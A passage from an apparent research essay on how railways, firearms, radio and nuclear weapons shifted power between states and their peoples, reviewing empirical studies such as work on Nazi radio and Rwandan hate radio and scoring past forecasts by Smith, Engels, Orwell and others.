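The main doubt is whether states built railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments under threat tended to take over existing railways rather than lay more track. Pengl, Müller-Crepon and colleagues (2025), in *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, describe more military building than this suggests. Austria extended lines toward Russia and into Italy to move troops quickly, and Russia used railways to strengthen its borders. Still, the link between track and army size holds when Onorato and colleagues leave out Russia and Germany, where states were most likely to have built railways for this reason. It also mostly holds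 without the two world wars, although the link with the share of people in the military weakens.

### Rails to the capital and rails within a region

Railways let governments move troops against their own people as well as foreign enemies. In 1863 the tsar sent soldiers along the new line from St. Petersburg to Warsaw to crush a Polish revolt. Taken alone, this case suggests that railways centralized power by strengthening the state's control over its people.

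Pengl and colleagues checked this across Europe, except the British Isles, from 1816 to 1945. They divided each country into regions by the language people spoke and tracked the regions where a minority lived, such as the Czech lands of Austria-Hungary. For each year they recorded whether a region's people had made a first organized claim to autonomy or independence, begun a separatist civil war or broken away. They compared regions before and after their first railway with regions that still had none.

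On average, such an event happened about 1.1 times per hundred region-years. The first railway added about 1.5 to that rate, or 2.1 when estimated with a method better suited to railways arriving at different times. Pengl and colleagues describe this as roughly a twofold increase. The risk rose almost immediately and faded only after about fifty years.

Governments may have built railways to places that were already restless. To address this, Pengl and colleagues simulated rail networks by computer. Each country got the length of track it really built each year, but the simulation placed lines only to connect as many people as possible, regardless of rebels or borders. Using the simulated networks as an instrument for the real ones, they estimated an increase of 2.3 events, which is similar to the estimate without the instrument but less precise.

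Railways reduced separatism where they improved a region's connections to the capital, but increased it where they improved connections among people within the region, probably because organizers could meet, recruit and spread news more easily. A one-standard-deviation improvement in connections to the capital cut the risk of separatism by about 70 percent of its average. The overall increase in separatism was concentrated in poor countries, in states that were bad at collecting taxes and among large minorities. Very small minorities became less likely to rebel when the railway came.

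Much of the increase comes from claims and civil wars. The effect on secession was small, and in some estimates Pengl and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. A group that forms a party to demand autonomy gains some bargaining power but may never get what it asks for. Railways therefore spread the capacity to resist, but it is much less clear who won.

### What Smith and Engels expected

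In his best-known claim about guns, Smith argued that they give rich nations an advantage over poor ones because they are expensive. He said civilized countries had struggled to defend themselves against poorer peoples in ancient times, and that the reverse was true in modern times. He thought firearms would help civilization last and spread, even though they looked so harmful.

After Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, Engels predicted that competition would force European states to spend more on arms every year and to conscript more of their people. He expected the spending to ruin them "within a few years." He also thought conscription would teach everyone to use weapons, and that once the workers and peasants had a will of their own, the armies of the princes would become armies of the people. Left Voice, a socialist website that admires Engels, quotes another of his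 forecasts, from the late 1880s, that a general European war would end in "universal exhaustion" with crowns rolling in the gutters.

| Forecast | Level of power | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1776: costly firearms favor rich nations over poor ones | Between states | European states conquered much of the world, then lost most of it after 1945 | Too vague: no date |
| Smith, 1776: one more campaign may make the American militia a match for British regulars | Between a state and its people | A British army surrendered at Saratoga in 1777 | Right, though hedged |
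| Engels, 1877: military spending will ruin the continental powers within a few years | Between a state and its people | They kept paying until 1914 | Wrong |
| Engels, 1877: conscripts will turn on their rulers and end standing armies | Between a state and its people | Soldiers joined revolutions in 1917 and 1918; standing armies survived | Too vague: no date |
| Engels, late 1880s: a general war will topple monarchs | Between a state and its people | The Russian, German and Austrian emperors fell in 1917 and 1918 | Right, if the war counts as the date |

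Smith's view that firearms favor rich countries held up well for a long time. Hariri and Wingender cite an earlier finding that the richer side won almost 80 percent of wars between states. In their sample of 103 such wars between 1816 and 2007, attackers with better arms than their target won 89 percent of the time, while those with worse arms won 50 percent. Part of that gap arose because better-armed countries also tended to have more people and industry. But Smith's argument depended on firearms staying expensive, and rifles became cheap enough for poor states to buy in bulk. In 1896 Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to defeat an invading Italian army at Adwa.

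Engels's forecast about conscripts is harder to judge. In March 1917 soldiers of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds that their officers had ordered them to shoot, and the tsar fell within days. In November 1918 a mutiny of German sailors at Kiel set off the revolution that removed the Kaiser. Engels had described this mechanism correctly forty years earlier. But most of the tsar's conscripts had obeyed when he crushed the revolution of 1905, and in 1914 millions of workers went to war when their governments called them up. Engels hedged by saying that the change would come as soon as the people had "a will", which nobody can check until they act on it. The Soviet state that came out of the 1917 revolution also built one of the largest conscript armies in the world.

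Engels also wrongly judged that further improvements in weapons would matter little in the field, because armies already had rifles that took less time to load than to aim. Automatic machine guns followed within about a decade, then recoil-absorbing artillery, then tanks and aircraft. This error also weakens his political forecast, which assumed that the people and their rulers would go on using much the same weapons.

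### Twenty-nine technologies and fewer democracies

The new weapons let a small, loyal force defeat a large crowd. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) asked whether this advantage kept autocrats in power. They recorded when independent countries adopted each of 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, and compared those dates with when the countries became democratic.

They gave each country a score, which is a simple count:

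I = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₉

Each d is 1 if the country uses that technology or a better one of the same kind, and 0 otherwise. The 2025 version of the data, which Hariri and Wingender extended to cover 1816 to 2023, includes seven steps for small arms, from the flintlock musket to the assault rifle, two for machine guns and five for artillery. A country with the best of each but no tanks or aircraft scores 14. If it then buys an armed drone, the newest item on the list, it gains one point, the same as for an earlier change in rifle magazines, and scores 15.

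Comparing well-armed and badly armed autocracies directly would be misleading, since a dictator who fears an uprising may buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore built an instrument from the weapons of other countries, weighted by distance so that a country 500 kilometers away counts four times as much as one 2,000 kilometers away. The instrument is based on the idea that states copy the arms of those who could attack them. The 2025 data seem to support this, since countries adopted a weapon about three to seven years sooner if a neighbor had adopted it early.

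In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender concluded that the spread of these weapons had held back democracy around the world. Among autocracies at the same level of income, those with better arms than the median were half as likely to become democratic. The updated data suggest that better arms helped rulers withstand popular resistance. The start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratization a year later by 15 percentage points in autocracies with less advanced arms, but made almost no difference in those with more advanced arms. Better arms did not protect rulers from military coups, which makes sense because the officers who stage coups control the weapons.

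In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) re-ran the analysis for the Institute for Replication, which checks published research in the social sciences. They gave recently adopted weapons more weight than old ones, and left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results held, though some became less certain with the new weights.

Sen and colleagues doubt the instrument, which is neighbors' arms. Hariri and Wingender had defended it by reporting that it was not related to a country's income, trade or wars, any of which might affect democracy by another route. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument's values at random 1,000 times and counted how often chance produced a relationship as strong as the real one. This happened 21 times for wars between states, once for income and never for trade or for smaller military disputes. So the instrument probably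 is related to all of these, and some of the apparent effect of arms could be an effect of trade or conflict. But this test can make an accidental relationship look real, because shuffling ignores how slowly a country's neighbors and their arsenals change. Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished instrument because rebuilding it each time would have taken about ten days of computing.

Zhao's objection to using distance from Mainz also applies here. Neighboring countries share trade routes, allies and revolutions, as in Europe in 1848 and 1989. The finding that better-armed autocracies are less likely to democratize looks solid, but it is less certain how much of the difference the arms caused.

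### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Hariri and Wingender argue that in Western Europe, inexpensive small arms replaced costly cavalry just as the middle class was growing, and rulers who needed large armies and high taxes had to share power. In their account, tanks and aircraft reversed this in the twentieth century. These weapons cost far more per unit but did more damage per soldier and per dollar, so governments needed fewer soldiers and could repress revolts more easily. This resembles George Orwell's rule that cheap weapons favor ordinary people and expensive ones favor despots.

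Cheap weapons spread among states faster than costly ones, so a cheap weapon soon stops giving any one state an advantage. The breech-loading rifle, a cheap weapon that a soldier loads from the back of the barrel, fired three to five times as fast as older rifles. Few countries wanted it until Prussia used it to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, but by 1870 only a few states were without it. Early tanks and jet fighters, which were costly, had still not reached every state fifty years after the first country adopted them.

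The evidence is much weaker for power between a state and its people. The index gives a rifle and a fighter plane the same weight, so it cannot show which of them keeps autocrats in office. Much of the difference in how often well-armed and badly armed autocracies became democratic also arose before the Second World War, which fits the theory poorly. Tanks first fought in 1916 and many governments had few of them for years afterward, so rifles, machine guns and artillery probably explain a good part of the difference. Because the dataset records each type of weapon separately, researchers could test small arms and heavy weapons against each other. Even that test would leave out civilians' weapons, since the data cover only what governments own. A country where every farmer has a rifle can get the same score as one where only the army does.

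The evidence that costly weapons ended the mass army is mixed. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers at war after 1970, when guided missiles were becoming practical, had about 1.2 million fewer soldiers on average. But the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappeared when they left out the two world wars, and they found no clear sign that states with these missiles gave up conscription. Few great powers fought large wars after 1970, and a country that faces no invasion has little reason to raise a mass army, whatever missiles it owns.

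### Why the same rifle helped different people

In his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, Engels doubted that armed citizens could still win a street battle. In 1848, he wrote, both sides had fired simple muskets, and rebels could make their own ammunition from powder and lead. By 1895 soldiers carried magazine rifles that he thought shot four times as far and ten times as fast. Rebels might capture some, but each model needed its own cartridges, which only a factory could make. The government could also double a city's garrison within a day by rail.

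Who controls a rifle's supplies and what weapons the other side has therefore matter more than what the rifle can do. A farmer's rifle was a serious weapon against infantry with muskets, but much less so against machine guns and artillery. Its value also depended on whether the government needed the farmer as a soldier. A state that had to conscript millions gave rifles to people it could not easily replace, whereas a state with a small professional army could keep the same rifles for soldiers chosen for their loyalty.

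Timing also mattered. In Western Europe, the firms that made weapons also made steel and machinery, so the economy changed along with the army, and demands for political rights grew about as fast as the means to suppress them. Elsewhere, as Hariri and Wingender point out, countries that were centuries behind in economic development were often only decades behind in arms. Their rulers could buy modern rifles before there was much of a middle class to demand political rights.

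Soldiers could always refuse to fire. Engels thought that when barricades worked, it was mostly because they made troops hesitate. The garrison that brought down the tsar in 1917 had the same kind of rifles as the troops who had saved him in 1905. If weapons let a few people do the work of thousands, a ruler has fewer soldiers who might change sides. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and others have extended this reasoning to automated armies.

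## Radio, from the 1890s to the 1990s

Before radio, most people got political news from a newspaper or from someone nearby. Radio let one person talk to millions at once, but Guglielmo Marconi first sold it, in the late 1890s, as a wireless telegraph. His customers were mainly shipping companies and navies that wanted to exchange messages in Morse code. Anyone with a receiver in range could listen in by tuning to the transmitter's frequency, which was a defect for private messages.

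### From amateurs to networks

Until 1912, anyone in the United States could build a radio set from cheap parts and transmit without a license. Thousands did, many of them teenage boys. Almost every listener could also transmit, and hobbyists liked being able to hear everyone. In 1995, Wired magazine compared early radio with the internet.

Interference limited the number of stations, because two stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. By the end of the 1920s, American regulators had set aside the frequencies from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz for broadcasting and divided them into 96 channels, spaced 10 kilohertz apart. Weak stations in distant towns can share a channel, but a station broadcasting to half the country needs one to itself.

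Congress began rationing frequencies after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. McCourt, reviewing Susan Douglas's history *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987), writes that the Radio Act of 1912 gave the best frequencies to the military and to companies, above all Marconi's, and assigned the amateurs to short waves, which few people then thought useful. In the First World War, the armed forces recruited many of the same amateurs who had fought the Navy over the airwaves.

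Patents further limited competition, because a good radio set used inventions owned by several companies. The U.S. Navy did not want to depend on Marconi's British-based firm, so in 1919 General Electric took over the firm's American subsidiary and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Within two years, General Electric and RCA had agreed to share patents with Westinghouse and the telephone company AT&T, and newcomers who wanted to make good equipment generally had to negotiate with this group.

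The Nation's *Radio as a Revolutionist* (1922) reported an estimate by Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, that between 600,000 and a million Americans had receivers, most of them acquired in the past year. Many of these amateurs still wanted to send messages as well as receive them, and the article said the resulting interference already called for federal regulation.

Smulyan (1994), in *Selling Radio*, traces the use of advertising to pay for programs partly to a choice of equipment. Listeners wanted national programs, and companies considered very powerful stations and short-wave relays before choosing to link local stations by telephone line. Weeks, in *Order Out of Chaos*, dates the breakthrough to 1924, when linked stations carried the party conventions. Renting the lines was expensive, and advertising could cover the cost. Many listeners hated the idea and many businesses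 doubted it would work, and Smulyan argues that nothing about the outcome was inevitable.

In the mid-1920s, universities, churches and civic groups still ran about a third of American stations, according to *Today's Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago* (Schulman, 2023). Officials then began to judge stations by their equipment and engineering, giving little weight to the variety of their programs. They created 40 "clear channels", each reserved for a single station, and gave nearly all licenses to commercial stations that belonged, or would soon belong, to the NBC and CBS networks. Officials had to choose among applicants because channels were scarce, but they could have chosen other stations.

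### Networks and state broadcasters

Other governments facing the same shortage chose differently. Britain gave the BBC a monopoly and funded it with a fee on households with a radio. In Germany, the post office and private investors set up nine regional companies in 1923 and 1924, and listeners paid two marks a month, about the price of a newspaper subscription. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) describes how one agency soon produced all the political news, the state took a majority stake in that agency, and a 1926 regulation banned all political content.

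The systems were much alike for listeners, since a few stations broadcast and everyone else listened, but politicians got on the air in different ways. American candidates could buy time, and Strömberg (1999) reports in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* that the two parties spent nearly $5 million on radio in the 1932 campaign. German politicians needed the government's permission. When the government allowed campaign broadcasts in 1930, it gave time to every major party except the Nazis and the Communists. In the 1932 presidential election, it gave time only to the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, who was running against Adolf Hitler.

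A German chancellor could order an opponent kept off the air, while an American president would have had to pressure several companies, though these depended on the government for their licenses.

### What people expected

Many Americans thought radio would unite the country. In 1924 the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert wrote that it made "vast numbers of geographically scattered people think in unison" (quoted in Schulman). He thought radio could make any home an extension of Carnegie Hall or Harvard (America in Class, *The Radio as New Technology*, 2013). He also thought critics had been wrong to dismiss radio for its lack of secrecy, because broadcasting benefited from being public. He expected the president to become a real personality to voters who had known him only as a name.

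That July Helen Bullitt Lowry wrote in the New York Times Magazine that within a year radio had made politics "the possession, not of the few, but of the very general public." Lowry thought that party bosses and their methods would have to change, but declined to say whether this would be for the better. She thought only two of the nominating speeches at that summer's conventions had worked on air, one of them by Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933. Sunday Magazine's *Political Revolution by Radio* reprints parts of the article.

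Others expected a speaker's personality to matter less. Popular Mechanics, in *Political Spellbinding by Radio* (1924), held that a distant listener cared only about the words. James Harbord, the president of RCA, based a theory of democracy on this idea in an April 1929 essay, excerpted in America in Class's *The Radio*. He argued that a crowd stirs up its members, whereas someone listening at home is "free from the contagion of the crowd" and responds only to logic. He predicted that voters would see as well as hear the candidates in the 1932 campaign, and that international broadcasting would soon help bring lasting peace.

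Harbord was answering the pulp novelist Jack Woodford. A month earlier, in the same magazine, Woodford had complained that radio was "just another disintegrating toy", full of advertisements and bad jazz, and headed for oblivion.

Some writers worried about radio's effect on independent thought. In 1922 The Nation asked whether anyone could still think for himself once the "favored spokesman" of those who controlled the stations spoke in every home every night. By 1933 Hilda Matheson, who had run the BBC's talks department, thought radio would either strengthen people's ability to think or become "a huge agency of standardization", as quoted in American Heritage's *How the novelty item of 1920 became the world-straddling colossus of 1940*.

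The German playwright Bertolt Brecht proposed in *The radio as a communications apparatus* (1932) that radio should receive as well as transmit, and so "let the listener speak as well as hear." Ströhl, in *"There was nothing to say": Bertolt Brecht and the radio*, explains that Brecht saw no technical obstacle, but thought the people in charge had no interest in letting everyone else criticize them on the air. Ströhl also points out a problem with the plan, since better radio might improve society but would probably take a different society to build.

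Brecht was partly right. The amateurs had already shown that ordinary people could transmit, and regulators could have left them more frequencies. But 60 million Germans could not all have broadcast on a hundred or so channels. Still, many more groups could have taken turns, and stations could have put listeners on the air. The scarcity of channels therefore better explains why there were few stations than why so few people spoke on them.

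### Germany before and after January 1933

Control of German radio changed on a known date, while the transmitters and receivers stayed much the same. Adena and colleagues used this change to study how radio's political effect depended on who controlled it. They divide the years before the Second World War into three periods. Until 1929 the stations broadcast mostly music, lectures, sports and weather. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against paying war reparations, and the government responded with radio speeches. From then on political news favored the government.

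Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. Nazi politicians had appeared on the radio four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the March 5 election they appeared 28 times, and Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke 16 times.

To find out where people could listen, Adena and colleagues calculated the signal strength in more than 900 districts from each transmitter's position and power and the terrain in between. They then used subscription figures to convert signal strength into a predicted share of subscribing households. Extra signal made a difference only in a middle range, because reception was still too poor below it and already good above it.

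Transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway. The researchers therefore allowed for each district's population, distance from a large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and votes in 1924, when few people had radio. To combine several elections, they used an equation that in simplified form is:

Nazi vote share = b × slant × exposure + district + election + other factors

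Exposure is the predicted share of subscribers. Slant is 0 for the 1928 election, −1 for the three elections from 1930 to 1932, and +1 for March 1933. The district term accounts for fixed differences between districts, and the election term accounts for the national swing. A positive b means radio moved votes toward whichever side controlled it. They found that a rise of 8.2 percentage points in predicted subscriptions lowered the Nazi vote share by about one percentage point in the elections from 1930 to 1932 and raised it by about one point in March 1933.

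They also estimated the two turning points separately. In September 1930 each additional point of predicted subscriptions lowered the Nazi gain by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76 percent, so radio reduced the Nazi vote by about 4.1 points (0.217 × 18.76). Without radio the party would have won roughly 22.3 percent instead of 18.2, not far behind the Social Democrats' 24.5. In March 1933 each additional point raised the Nazi gain by 0.128 points, and the average predicted rate was 22.83 percent, so radio added about 2.9 points. Without it the party would have won 41.0 percent instead of 43.9.

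The Nazis' share of the vote grew from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, when they had hardly any access to radio. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, was therefore exaggerating when he said in August 1933 that they could not have taken power without it.

The Weimar governments seem to have used radio more effectively than the Nazis did at first. If each subscription reached four voters, the broadcasts of 1930 persuaded 36.8 percent of the audience not to vote for extremists, while those of 1933 persuaded 9.8 percent to vote for the Nazis. The Nazis had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Adena and colleagues add that it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it.

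Radio had no clear effect on how many people joined the Nazi party in 1932. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 percent of the new members in the first two months of Nazi control to radio. They get that figure by comparison with a hypothetical Germany without radio, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Germany held no meaningful elections after 1933, so for the later 1930s they looked at how ordinary people treated Jews. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength was associated with 21 percent more deportations of Jews before 1942, when deportations still depended largely on denunciations by neighbors, and with 22 percent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. They found no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials had organized.

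The effect of radio in individual towns could differ greatly from these averages. Among towns that had Jewish communities in the fourteenth century, Adena and colleagues compared those that had massacred Jews during the Black Death with those that had not. The effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average in towns with massacres. In the other towns, propaganda backfired, and the same increase in signal strength was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Listeners who knew the message was false may have concluded that the regime was dangerous, and some may have hidden Jews. If broadcasts had only signaled that nobody would punish persecution, they should not have reduced it anywhere. However, events in 1349 are an indirect measure of attitudes in 1937, and these towns may have differed in other ways.

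Zhao's objection to distance from Mainz applies here too, since neighboring districts share a transmitter and are alike in many other ways. But to explain the results, a hidden regional difference would have had to push voters away from the Nazis in 1930 and toward them in 1933. Adena and colleagues also checked 120 links between later signal strength and votes from 1920 to 1928, before political broadcasting. Four were statistically significant by the usual test, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

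The estimate for 1933 is more open to doubt. By late 1932, districts with good reception had fewer Nazi voters than they otherwise would have had, so the party had more people left to win there once it began arresting opponents and restricting the press. Some of the gain could be the Nazi vote in these districts catching up with its level elsewhere, and some could have come simply from the end of the anti-Nazi broadcasts.

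### The same stations under new control

New transmitters can't explain the reversal. Adena and colleagues repeated the comparison using signal strength from one year at a time between 1928 and 1933. Whichever year they used, better reception was associated with smaller Nazi gains in 1930 and larger ones in 1933. A study done in December 1932 could have shown that German radio was helping to protect democracy, but that conclusion would have been out of date by March 1933.

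Under both governments, a few stations broadcast and everyone else listened. By that measure, German radio centralized power over belief throughout, and the change of chancellor determined who held that power. The equipment allowed one person to address millions, and the licensing system barred almost everyone else from doing so.

Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help protect a young democracy. The result for 1930 supports this, but the ban worked only because the government could decide who spoke on the radio. In the second half of 1932, Franz von Papen's government tightened this control by putting the regional companies under the interior ministry and requiring a daily "Government Hour". Hitler took over the system a few months later and shut out every party except his own and its coalition partner. If Germany had had several independent broadcasters,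 the Nazis might have had more airtime in 1930 but less control over radio in 1933.

The Nazis expanded the audience only afterward. In August 1933 they unveiled the *Volksempfänger*, or "people's receiver", a cheap radio that Goebbels had commissioned. The share of German households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to about two-thirds in 1938. The regime also prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations.

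### Relief money in the United States

Radio can give listeners power if it helps them hold politicians to account. Strömberg argues that before radio, a promise to farmers won few votes because many farmers had no daily newspaper and never heard about the promise. Once they had radios, a politician could make the promise to them directly and claim credit for keeping it. Radio also reached people who could not read well. If this argument is right, politicians would have spent more on places with more listeners.

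Strömberg tested this on the Federal Emergency Relief Act, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935. Governors divided the money among their counties, and radio ownership varied enormously, from 5 percent of households in Mississippi to 63 percent in New Jersey. Across about 3,000 counties, each additional percentage point of households with radios went with 0.62 percent more relief spending. Strömberg splits this into two parts:

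0.55 + (0.11 × 0.59) ≈ 0.62

The 0.55 is the direct effect of having better-informed voters. The rest of the effect comes through turnout. Each percentage point of radio ownership raised turnout by 0.11 percentage points, and each percentage point of turnout raised spending by 0.59 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in ownership raised spending by 11 percent. Strömberg's published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), reports the same main finding.

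Richer counties had more radios, but governors gave richer counties less relief when other factors were equal, so wealth is unlikely to explain why counties with more radios received more. A more serious worry is that counties with many radios may also have had better-organized officials who were good at getting grants.

If the effect is real, radio let more people bargain with their governors. But in Strömberg's model each state has a fixed budget, so relief money that went to counties with radios came from counties without them. People who could not read also lost out, since each additional percentage point of illiteracy was associated with about 2 percent less relief.

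The same stations gave the president a new way to influence people. *Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte, 2020) found that cities with more exposure to Roosevelt's 1935 radio talk on his social policies then spent more on durable goods. American radio could strengthen both listeners and the president, since voters who hear a promise can believe it and also demand that the speaker keep it.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

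In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organized the killing of at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Few Rwandans had televisions or regular newspapers. The most popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

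Rwanda is so hilly that one village can have good radio reception while a similar village behind a ridge has none. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this nearly random variation to compare how many people from each village were later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage by RTLM, a station that called for genocide, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participants. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the effect came from RTLM's message.

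Prosecutors charged about 509,000 people, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 of them, or 10 percent, to the station. This suggests that about 458,000 would have taken part without RTLM, which is the comparison that Dahl's definition of power requires. Much of the effect spread beyond the station's listeners. RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it, and about 16,000 more through the influence of neighboring villages.

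The estimate is based on signal coverage, which shows where people could listen, not whether they did. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) notes that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's can't disprove this. The two views are fairly compatible, since RTLM may have drawn in 51,000 people only because militias and officials were already organizing the killing.

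RTLM was formally private, but members of the extremist movement founded it, the president backed it, and one founder had run the agency that regulated the media. Private ownership does little to spread power if the owners and the government belong to the same faction.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Level of power | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaempffert, 1924: radio is making a scattered country think in unison | Over what people believe | A few networks reached most Americans for decades, but listeners still disagreed | Mixed |
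| Lowry, 1924: politics now belongs to the general public, and bosses must change | Between a state and its people | Millions followed politics directly; party leaders kept much of their control over nominations until about 1970 | Mixed |
| Woodford, 1929: radio is headed for oblivion | None stated | By 1940 more voters named radio than newspapers as their main source on the campaign | Too vague: no date |
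| Harbord, 1929: home listening removes mob feeling from politics | Over what people believe | Broadcasters stirred up hatred in several countries | Wrong |
| Harbord, 1929: international radio will soon help bring lasting peace | Between states | The Second World War began ten years later | Wrong |
| Matheson, 1933: radio will strengthen independent thought or standardize it | Over what people believe | Either result would fit | Too vague: no direction |

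Schulman is kinder to Kaempffert and credits him with foreseeing that radio would create a national audience and a new style of politics, though that audience has since broken up. Kaempffert also correctly predicted that voters would respond to a president's personality, while Popular Mechanics had expected only the words to count. But Kaempffert did not consider who would choose what the whole country heard.

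Harbord's forecast about television was wrong too, because few Americans watched a presidential campaign until about 1952. His larger mistake was to assume that people who listened apart would think calmly. In the 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who increasingly attacked Jews, drew millions of American listeners at home. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion frightened some of its audience. *Radio's America* recounts that the journalist Dorothy Thompson wrote that it showed "how easy it is to start a mass delusion", but historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. People also listened together, as when the Nazis organized group listening at party branches. As for peace, Orwell thought by 1945 that radio had insulated nations from one another.

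The Nation's 1922 question about who controlled the stations can't be scored, because it wasn't a prediction. But control of the stations made more difference in Germany than anything Harbord or Kaempffert wrote about.

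## Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and solar power, from 1945 to today

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, and the hardest part of making one is obtaining the right atoms. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use, and separating it from the rest is very difficult. During the Second World War the United States built enormous plants to do this, along with reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The project had cost about $2 billion by the time American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

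In 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. People disagreed about how long that would last, and about how the bomb would change governments' power over one another and over their own people.

### Orwell's rule about cheap and costly weapons

In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the bomb's political effect would depend on how hard it was to make, a question he complained hardly anyone was asking. He concluded from the history of weapons that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

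He applied the rule to the bomb in these steps:

1. Muskets and early rifles were cheap and easy to get. They helped the American and French revolutions succeed, and let peoples such as the Boers and the Ethiopians fight for their independence.
2. Later weapons needed heavy industry, so fewer states could fight a major war. Orwell counted five in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought there might eventually be two.
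3. A cheap bomb would have reversed this trend by wiping out the difference between large and small states and weakening every government's hold on its people. But President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries could make one.
4. The Soviet Union would probably have the bomb within a few years. Two or three super-states would then divide the world, unable to conquer one another.
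5. They would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, and would threaten only people who could not retaliate.
6. Large wars might end, but the oppressed would lose all power to revolt. Orwell called this a "peace that is no peace".

Orwell predicted that, because the bomb was expensive, power would gather in a few states and, within those states, in a few rulers. The record since then supports his claim about states much better than his claim about rulers.

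### Power between states

The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in August 1949. For the next four decades, it and the United States led rival blocs but avoided open war with each other. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Orwell's third super-state, in East Asia and led by China, took much longer to appear.

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly count by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in stockpiles for possible use. The United States and Russia held around 83 percent of those stockpiled warheads. China, in third place, had about 620 warheads.

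Orwell also expected the owners of the bomb to dominate everyone else, and he was mostly wrong. France gave up Algeria in 1962, the United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, all while they had nuclear weapons. Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina did not. In Dahl's terms, a threat adds power only if it makes the other side more likely to comply, and the Vietnamese and the Argentines evidently doubted that anyone would carry out a nuclear threat.

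Orwell thought the atomic bomb had made the outlook for "subject peoples" still more hopeless. But membership of the United Nations rose from 51 states in 1945 to 144 in 1975, mostly because colonies became independent. The bomb probably had little to do with their independence, but it did not prevent it.

Nuclear weapons have been more useful for resisting other states than for commanding them. North Korea is one of the world's poorest countries, but SIPRI estimates that it has assembled about 60 warheads, which make an American invasion far more dangerous. Among states, the bomb both centralizes power, because few have it, and decentralizes power, because a poor state that gets it can stand up to a much richer one. It doesn't fully protect a state from attack. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both sides then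 took steps to avoid escalation.

### Forecasting the end of the American monopoly

On June 11, 1945, before the first bomb test, a committee of scientists working on the bomb told the government that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than "a few years" (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940, and American scientists who knew the secrets would return to universities after the war and keep working on related problems. The United States also could not corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and very likely had some. *The Franck Report* estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the existing American lead, and eight or ten to catch up with the United States if it kept working hard.

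The Soviet test came four years and two months later. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed it had little good uranium ore. American intelligence forecasts were more accurate than Groves's but less accurate than the scientists'. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of nuclear forecasts, the CIA circulated a report five days before the test that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

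The Franck Report was less accurate about when other countries would catch up with the United States. The Soviet Union had a true hydrogen bomb by 1955, three years after the United States. But it then had roughly 200 warheads against more than 2,000 American ones, and it did not catch up in numbers until the 1970s. The report also badly underestimated how powerful the bombs would become. It expected a bomb ten years later to equal perhaps 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test reached about that level five weeks after the report was written, and in 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 750 times as powerful. The report could predict the end of the American monopoly without foreseeing the hydrogen bomb, because the monopoly depended on facts already known about ore, people and published physics.

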